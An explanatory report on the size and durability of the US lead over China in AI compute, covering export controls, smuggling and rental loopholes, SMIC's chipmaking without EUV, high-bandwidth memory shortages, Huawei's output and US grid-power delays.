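# Export-Control Loopholes and the Durability of a Lead in AI Chips and Chipmaking

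## What is a compute lead, and how large is it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots run on specialised chips, and the United States and its partners dominate their supply. American companies design most of the leading chips, a single Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of them, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their export to China. The result is a compute lead, a gap between two countries, or groups of countries, in the AI computing power ("compute") they hold or can use. China has still obtained a good deal of foreign compute, some lawfully and some by smuggling, and it also makes its own chips. How long the lead lasts depends on how fast these sources grow compared with the American supply.

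The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. An exporter needs a licence from BIS to ship a controlled item to a restricted destination. Each licence covers a specific item, buyer and use, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions. BIS can also bring a chip under control years after its release. Nvidia, the largest American designer of AI chips, made the H20 to comply with the rules at the time and sold it in China until April 2025, when, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on it.

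### What the chips do

An AI chip performs many multiplications and additions at the same time. An AI model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To train a model, a developer runs data through it, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until further rounds bring little improvement. Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the chips read them from memory and calculate the answer piece by piece. Training therefore depends most on arithmetic speed and fast links between chips, while inference depends more on how much memory a chip has and how quickly the chip can read it.

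Training and inference both take thousands of chips working together. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the training of GPT-4 at about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip from which most AI chips descend) and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. The compute behind notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the deep-learning era began, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Inference adds to the demand because additional users and longer tasks take up more chip time. A developer short of chips can still build a good model, but it has to train a smaller one or wait longer for it, run fewer experiments, and turn customers away.

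### Units of measurement

Chips differ so much in computing power that the number of chips is a poor measure of total capacity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. ("8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers the chip works with, and "dense" means that the chip skips none of the arithmetic.) For example, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100e.

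US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying by bit length makes chips comparable across number formats. The same chip does about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so multiplying by twice the bit length gives the same 15,800. Most chips therefore rank in the same order under either unit.

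ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip-by-chip count from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, lists both units sold and their H100e. Dividing one by the other gives the value of a single chip:

| Chip | H100e per chip | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 15,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 12,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 5,300 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 5,000 |
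| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 2,400 |

Both units are based on paper specifications and leave out memory. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic capacity, yet Nvidia gave it so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running models. Epoch AI has built a second index, for inference, that accounts for memory and the links between chips. As the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) relays, world capacity on that index grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation supplied about 73% of the inference capacity but only half of the 8-bit capacity. China has had Blackwell chips mainly through smuggling and rental, so although H100e undervalues the H20, it probably also understates the American advantage in running models,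 at least for the newest hardware. The inference index is also based on paper specifications, and in a test with one large model, a top Blackwell system delivered about half the throughput the index predicted.

### Stock and flow, owning and using, gap and ratio

The stock of compute is the amount that exists at a given moment, and the flow is the amount manufacturers add each quarter or year. The size of the stock depends on whether one counts chips sold or chips running. Chip designers had sold a total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only about 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes one quarter to go from delivery to operation. If it takes two quarters, the estimate drops to about 12 million.

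Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives an older Epoch figure that still circulates, 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That figure describes growth in the total stock rather than quarterly sales, and its period includes the 2023 surge.

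Old chips matter little at this rate of growth. If the compute sold each year is 2.5 times the previous year's, and has been for some time, chips from the last twelve months make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of all compute ever sold, and those from the last two years make up 84%. A country's share of the stock therefore moves towards its share of recent sales within about two years. At present this favours the United States. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data, gives the American share of new compute as 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Large new sales to China would have the opposite effect, since two years of them could outweigh all earlier sales.

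Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and rented nearly all of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) therefore warns that its figures track ownership and don't show who uses the chips. The difference is large for China. When a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia, it does the computing there on chips that never enter China and may belong to an American firm.

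The lead can also grow in absolute terms while shrinking as a ratio. Suppose one country has 10 million H100e and its rival has 1 million. Over the next year, the leader doubles its stock to 20 million and the rival triples its stock to 3 million. The absolute gap has grown from 9 million to 17 million, while the ratio has fallen from 10 to under 7. The ratio is the better guide to how much research and service each side can carry out overall. Neither figure helps much in judging whether the rival can complete a single project of fixed size, such as training a particular model, because the rival only needs enough chips for that project.

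### The size of the lead

CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. Epoch AI measures compute in H100e and finds a much wider lead, about seven to one. The October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, based on customs records and production data, is that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself.

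Most of the disagreement comes from whether estimates are in chips or in computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports on the same Epoch data and puts China at about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% by computing power, so the average chip in China has roughly half the power of the average chip elsewhere. The 4.6 million chips in the CSIS figure consist of 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, 1.9 million Huawei Ascends, and 790,000 older Nvidia chips ranging in power from an A100 to an H100. At the values in the table above, they come to between 1.2 and 2.5 million H100e. The CSIS figure was also a forecast, and it was high for China. CSIS assumed 1.9 million Ascends, where ChinaTalk, working from Epoch's later data, finds about 1.25 million, and 1.9 million H20-class chips, where ChinaTalk finds about 1.5 million H20s.

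The remaining spread depends on which chips count as China's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025 and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at over 70%, a ratio of about fourteen to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a similar ratio of "roughly 16 times". Epoch's ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk tried to include both, and the components of its estimate show how much each changes the ratio. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, puts the share of compute deployed in the United States at 75%. Applied to the 20 million H100e sold, that share gives an American stock of 15 million, which the comparison below uses.

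| What counts as China's compute | H100e | American multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally abroad or made in China | 1.4 million | 11 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 8 |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 5 |

Rented chips are the largest component, at just over 1 million H100e, and also the least certain. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the last multiple could be between about three and eight. ChinaTalk also estimated the total by working backwards from the compute China's AI models would need, and again got about 2.8 million. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Official statistics do not narrow the range. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited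 and China discloses little.

The lower rows of the table are more relevant to what Chinese developers can actually use. They indicate an American lead of between five and eight to one at the end of 2025. The lead has probably widened since, given the American share of new chips in 2026.

Harithas argues in the CSIS paper that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, so national totals are the wrong measure. He judged that China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* partly supports him. It estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, reached 81,000 H100e in August 2026, so China can build at about that scale. But the largest American sites have grown since he wrote. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics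 of AI*, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world, which implies more than 1 million H100e there. Harithas expected this kind of growth, and wrote that pooling scarce chips would stop working once keeping up required millions of GPUs.

### What holds the lead up, and how it can shrink

The lead rests on chip fabrication and export controls. Fabrication supports it because, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and depends on three companies for memory and one for lithography machines. Export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the chips, or the equipment to make them, on the open market. Electricity also matters, since a chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load and cannot run if the grid cannot supply it, but Banyan Hill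 counts enormous generating capacity among China's advantages in AI.

Compute, or the benefit of it, can still reach China in several ways. BIS can license sales, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres. Smugglers can evade the controls, and Epoch's median estimate is that they had moved 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Chinese manufacturers can substitute their own chips for foreign ones, though Epoch expects Huawei, the biggest of them, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers can also copy American developers' work, for instance by training a model on the outputs of a stronger American one (distillation), which gives them part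 of what American chips produced without any transfer of chips.

Some of these routes are loopholes, which the rules in force at the time allow, whereas smuggling breaks the rules. Either can produce leakage, a continuing flow of part of the advantage to the rival. Estimating how long the lead will last also requires a rate, the transfer hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that the advantage, or a stated part of it, passes to the rival. The term is not standard in export-control writing. It adapts the hazard rate from statistics, which engineers use for the chance that a machine still working today will fail in the coming month.

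## Why is chip fabrication the hardest part of the lead to copy?

A chip fabrication plant, or fab, makes circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer, usually 300 mm across. It builds each circuit up in dozens of patterned layers, and each layer requires another round of coating, printing, etching and cleaning. Machines then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. The dies that work go to a packaging plant, which joins them to memory to make a finished AI chip.

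China's nearest equivalent to TSMC is SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation). It is the only Chinese contract chipmaker able to mass-produce "7-nanometre" (7nm) class processors, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. The term "7nm" names a process generation and no longer corresponds to any dimension on the chip. Nvidia last used a 7nm process for the A100, which it released in 2020.

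### Printing a 7nm chip without EUV

Lithography machines, or scanners, shine light through a patterned mask and a set of lenses onto a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line they can print depends on the wavelength of the light:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process and is about 0.28 at best in practice. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, so they can print lines 40 nm wide with their centers 80 nm apart. In a 7nm-class chip, the centers of the finest wires are about 40 nm apart. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nm light and can print lines with centers less than 30 nm apart in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls have kept them out of China.

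A fab without EUV can still reach the finer spacing by exposing the same layer several times. It prints every second line, etches the pattern into the wafer, applies a fresh coating, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Alternatively, it deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, which leaves two lines where there was one. Doing this twice turns one line into four. TSMC used DUV scanners to make its first 7nm chips in 2018. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, judges that an older ASML DUV scanner, the NXT:1980, can make 7nm-class chips and probably finer ones if the chipmaker accepts lower throughput and yield.

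Exposing a layer several times takes considerably more equipment and ruins more chips. Each exposure needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. A layer that goes through the scanner four times occupies it about four times as long, so the fab needs roughly four times as many scanners to maintain output. Each new pattern must also line up with the last one to within a few nanometres, or wires will touch or break. As an illustration, if multiple exposure added 60 passes and each pass ruined 0.5% of the dies, only 0.995^60, or about 74%, would survive the extra passes.

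SMIC has nevertheless made considerable progress with this method. Its newest process, N+3, is denser than TSMC's N6 but falls short of modern processes in performance and efficiency, according to *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026). *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) also reports progress in density and a significant gap in efficiency, based on a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on N+3.

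Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. It expects SMIC's next process to increase density by about 20%, and TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead until 2030. It also thinks China is unlikely to build machines that can replace ASML's best before then.

China does make simpler scanners. At a trade fair in November 2026, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment showed a model of its next "dry" lithography platform. The company says its machines have contributed to more than 10 million wafers on domestic production lines, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. A dry scanner has air between the lens and the wafer, where the best DUV machines have water, and this limits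 its aperture to about 0.93. By the formula above, its lines can be no closer than about 116 nm. Such a machine can print the coarser layers of an advanced chip and free imported scanners for the fine ones, but it cannot replace those scanners.

### Etching, deposition and yield

Etching removes material where the printed pattern leaves it exposed, and deposition adds thin films. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading makers of these tools. Chinese suppliers have made more progress with these tools than in lithography. For example, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Naura has developed a two-step etching process for future three-dimensional memory chips. SMIC depends heavily on both kinds of tool because every extra exposure requires more etching and often more deposition.

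Yield is the share of dies that work. One badly placed defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. If defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives an example. If a phone chip of 137 mm² yields 70%, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, then a die of 800 mm² on the same line yields only 12%. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reported yields below 50% for SMIC at 7nm and about 90% for TSMC. Those figures are from mid-2025, and a single number for a whole process is loose because yield varies so much with die size.

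Huawei seems to have dealt with low yields by making its dies smaller. Its Ascend 910C, the top model of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller die raises the yield from 18% to 35%. The newer chip is also less powerful. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) suggested that this apparent step backwards could mean SMIC was struggling to make large dies and that TSMC had made most of the earlier ones. Epoch AI also thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies.

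### From wafers to working chips

The packaging plant places the logic dies and the memory side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC also leads in packaging, and plans to increase the size of its packages from 5.5 times that of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. China lags less in packaging than in lithography. Its packaging companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience, and they can still import many of the tools they need.

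Huawei therefore plans to make up for its older process through packaging, by stacking logic dies to fit more transistors in a given footprint without finer printing. It is starting with phone chips and does not expect to stack Ascend dies until 2030, because a stack works only if every die in it works. At the defect rate above, about half of two-die stacks would work for phone chips, but only about 1% would for 800 mm² dies.

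The steps so far allow a rough calculation of how many AI chips SMIC could support:

chips a year = wafers a month × 12 × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ logic dies per chip

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's Ascend chips needed at most 20,000 of them. A wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm² or 143 of 400 mm², allowing for its curved edge. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work.

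| | Large dies (910C) | Small dies (950) | Small dies, higher yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 | 143 |
| Die yield | 18% | 35% | 50% |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Working chips a year | 1.4 million | 4.8 million | 6.9 million |

In the middle column, 240,000 wafers a year hold 34 million dies, of which 12 million work. The working dies make 6 million pairs, and 4.8 million of these survive packaging. Each Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, compared with 0.77 of an H100 for the 910C, but the total more than doubles, from 1.1 million to 2.4 million H100e.

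These results depend on uncertain inputs. The 18% and 35% yields follow from Epoch's assumption about a phone chip, and the wafer numbers are forecasts from September 2025. Patel and colleagues also write that 20,000 wafers a month can produce millions of Ascend dies a month. That cannot be right for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of that size, even if every die works.

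Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, most of them 950s. On these figures, Huawei has wafers to spare, but other Chinese designers may not. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that SMIC's capacity is a more immediate constraint on them than their ability to design chips.

SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. That rate covers everything SMIC makes, and 60,000 advanced wafers would be about 12% of its total capacity, so the rate is weak evidence about the 7nm lines.

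### Why memory may run out first

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary memory dies (DRAM) that are thinned, stacked and joined by vertical wires through the silicon. Nvidia buys it from three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Losses compound with each layer added to the stack. If each layer had a 97% chance of bonding correctly, for example, 78% of eight-layer stacks would work, compared with 69% of twelve-layer stacks.

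China's largest memory maker, CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), has grown quickly in ordinary DRAM, taking 9% of world revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). The article also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that CXMT could have about 15% of world wafer capacity by 2028. HBM has proved harder for CXMT. Its HBM3 was due in the first half of 2026, but after that year's Semicon China trade fair, Telepolis' *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak* reported that production was still limited to short trial runs.

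*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November 2026. CXMT had reportedly begun "risk production" of the more advanced HBM3E, meaning it was running early wafers before the process was proven. The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic. Its *Escape Velocity* puts CXMT one generation behind the leaders, shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, whereas Epoch AI puts the lag at two generations. Even if Futurum is right about the technology, Downing's later report makes large quantities doubtful.

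Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without disclosing who makes it. Epoch AI expects about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to use HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC. That estimate is probably too high if neither company has reached volume production, unless one of them makes Huawei's HBM.

HBM sets a limit on output that is simple to calculate:

chips = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

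Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Each 910C takes eight stacks, so 2 million would supply 250,000 chips if packaging never failed and 200,000 if it succeeded 80% of the time. The upper end of their range would need at least 2.4 million stacks. They also calculate that the 13 million foreign stacks China had acquired would supply 1.6 million 910Cs. That figure also leaves out packaging losses, and an 80% yield would reduce it to 1.3 million.

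The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 that uses HBM, needs only four stacks, so CXMT's 2 million would be enough for 400,000 of them. Epoch's 240,000 is within this range, but it isn't an independent check because it relies partly on SemiAnalysis data. The wafers in the table above could support about seven times as many 910Cs, or twelve times as many 950s, as Chinese memory could.

Huawei can plan for 1.5 million chips in 2026 because it has other sources of memory. One is foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile that Epoch expects to run out this year. Half of the planned chips are a version of the 950 that probably uses LPDDR, a slower memory common in phones. Huawei sells this version for the stage of inference when a model reads its input, which needs more arithmetic and less memory speed than writing the answer.

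Memory should become less of a constraint as CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and that this falls to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period, because its chips improve faster. Multiplying these ratios suggests that Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone, and about 100 times as much in 2028. Epoch roughly calculates that even in an optimistic scenario for 2030, with Chinese memory capacity well above most forecasts, Huawei would produce only 12% to 18% as much computing power as Nvidia will in 2028.

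### A quarter of the chips, 4% of the computing power

A widely repeated estimate is that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI developer arguing for tighter export controls, uses this estimate as evidence that the compute gap is widening. The figures come from a deliberately generous scenario in Chris McGuire's December 2025 paper for CFR, which assumes twice as many Huawei chips as his median case. His median case gives Huawei under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic does not mention that the figures it uses come from the generous scenario.

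Counting chips makes Huawei look much closer to Nvidia, even in the same forecasts:

| Forecast | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei relative to Nvidia, by number | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, high case, 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| CFR, high case, 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |
| CFR, median case, 2026 | 1 million | 6.75 million | 15% | under 3% |
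| CFR, median case, 2027 | 2 million | 10.1 million | 20% | 1% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% | under 4% |

As with the national totals, Huawei's share looks smaller in computing power than in number of chips because its chips are weaker. Epoch estimates that the average Huawei chip of 2026 is equivalent to about 0.6 H100e and the average Nvidia chip to about 3.9. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about 15% of the power, so its total output has just under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. In McGuire's high case, Huawei gains on Nvidia in number of chips in 2027 but falls further behind in computing power, because McGuire assumed that Huawei would still be making the Ascend 950 while Nvidia moved on to much stronger chips.

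That assumption may now be out of date. Ma reports that Huawei has brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Huawei plans for each generation to double the performance of the last, so if every chip it made in 2027 were a 960, the 2% would become about 4%. The actual gain would be smaller, because factories take time to switch and the new chip also needs HBM.

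The percentage also depends on whether Huawei is compared with Nvidia alone or with the United States as a whole. Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. None of these percentages measures the compute lead, because China also buys, rents and smuggles foreign chips.

### What a fab needs besides its machines

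A finished chip works anywhere with electricity, cooling and a network connection, so shipping a server moves all of its computing power. Moving a fab's capacity takes far longer because the plant needs many kinds of machine from suppliers in several countries, and each machine needs spare parts, calibration and engineers who know how to repair it. A fab that has all its scanners but no one to maintain them will gradually lose output, which is why Anthropic wants the controls to cover the servicing of DUV scanners as well as their sale.

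Chip fabrication also needs practical knowledge that does not come with the equipment. Engineers raise yield, often over years, by running wafers, tracing each defect to the step that caused it, and adjusting that step. A company that bought every tool TSMC owns would still start with poor yields. Patel and colleagues attribute CXMT's rapid progress in DRAM partly to engineers it hired from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and partly to toolmakers that taught it individual process steps.

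Chinese experts differ on how much China still has to learn. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications analyst, told Global Times that the gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide". Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, told Ma that advanced manufacturing is still a key area where China lags, and that good chip designs are not enough if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up. SMIC's density, efficiency and reported yields fit Liu's account better.

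The slow build-up also makes the knowledge hard to take away. A smuggled shipment of chips adds to China's stock once and is outdated within a few years, while a fab whose engineers have learned to run it produces more chips every month. Those engineers can also apply what they have learned to the next process.

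## Does electricity supply protect the lead or weaken it?

A chip adds nothing to a country's usable compute until a data centre can power it. American developers have far more chips than Chinese developers do, but they may wait years for a grid connection. Chinese developers are short of chips but seem to get power easily. Electricity supply therefore does little to protect the American lead. Grid delays slow the growth of American compute, and China's power supply would let it put additional chips to work quickly.

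### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Processors use less than half of the electricity that an AI data centre draws. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their share at about 40%. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, the network between them, cooling, and losses in the power equipment. The number of H100e a site can run is therefore roughly:

H100e = site power × 0.4 ÷ chip watts per H100e

The table applies this to three chips, with an assumed 40% share for each. The power ratings and 16-bit speeds come from Blablová and Rahman.

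| Chip | Rated power | H100e per chip | Chip watts per H100e | H100e per gigawatt of site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 1,000 W | 2.28 | 440 | 910,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1.00 | 700 | 570,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 W | 0.76 | 920 | 430,000 |

For example, Meta is due to open the first phase of a new data centre by early 2028. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives its capacity as 1.7 gigawatts (GW), about the peak demand of Seattle. Around 680 megawatts (MW) would reach the processors, enough to run 680,000 B200s, which equal 1.5 million H100e. With Ascend 910Cs, the same site could provide only about 740,000 H100e.

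World totals are consistent with this method. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Dividing that by the 20 million H100e sold by then gives about 1,500 W per H100e, which is between the site-level figures for the B200 (1,100 W) and the H100 (1,750 W).

### Waiting for power in the United States

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use 950 by 2030, according to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. AI-focused sites used about a third of the 2025 total. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* reports an earlier IEA projection that the United States and China would account for almost 80% of the growth.

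Data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but they cluster in a few places. They use 5% of US electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, as Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) shows. They also accounted for about half the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*.

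American supply has grown slowly. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports that generating capacity has risen by 172 GW since 2010, or roughly 12 GW a year, to 1,318 GW. Much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts 84% of a coal plant's capacity as dependable at those times, compared with 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Replacing 1 GW of coal with 1 GW of solar therefore reduces dependable capacity from 840 MW to 130 MW. CSIS finds that dependable US capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk.

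CSIS says that new sites in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, wait up to seven years for power, and that the largest cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already have. In the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) find that grid connections can take five to ten years in many jurisdictions. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take about five.

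These delays matter because each year's new chips together need much more power than the previous year's. The computing power sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, so the power needed for new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). If American sites could add only the same amount of power every year, the compute they add would grow 1.4-fold a year, however many chips they could buy. China would then gain on the United States in new compute if its additions grew faster than that.

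### The Texas pause

State governments can add to the delays. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the applicants. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), the audit covers each project's financing, ownership, power and water use, and effects on nearby communities. ERCOT also postponed "Batch Zero", a study of how much power it could allocate to each project in the first group.

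In Texas, more than 1,800 projects were seeking grid connections totalling 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand is 91 GW, according to Casper (2026) in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. Developers will probably never build most of these projects. Ostrovsky estimates that AI data centres nationwide could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, less than a quarter of what data-centre developers had requested in Texas alone. The regulator also knew little about the applicants. Only 28 of the 377 companies it had asked about their water and power use had replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

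The order has two large exclusions: data centres outside ERCOT's territory, for example in El Paso, and those that supply their own power. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* predicts that the second exclusion will encourage developers to install gas generators on site. It also reports that New York began a year-long halt in July, which Jacobs describes as broader than the Texas pause.

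### A ceiling, or a matter of cost and delay?

Ostrovsky thinks American electricity supply will probably keep up with demand, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford the power. Spencer and Singh's figures support him on cost. They estimate that a leading AI data centre, including its chips, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build. One kilowatt running all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $1,500 at a typical US price of 17.5 cents each. Over five years that comes to about $7,700, so doubling the electricity price would raise the combined cost of building and powering the site by only about 15%.

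Developers can therefore afford expensive power if it arrives sooner. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Doing this on a national scale is harder. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, and turbines are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for US data centres, but developers have started clearing land or building on only about a fifth of them.

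The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. After allowing for the extra generators, that would supply roughly 9 to 21 GW of data centres. At the B200's efficiency, those data centres could run the equivalent of 8 to 19 million H100s, compared with the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

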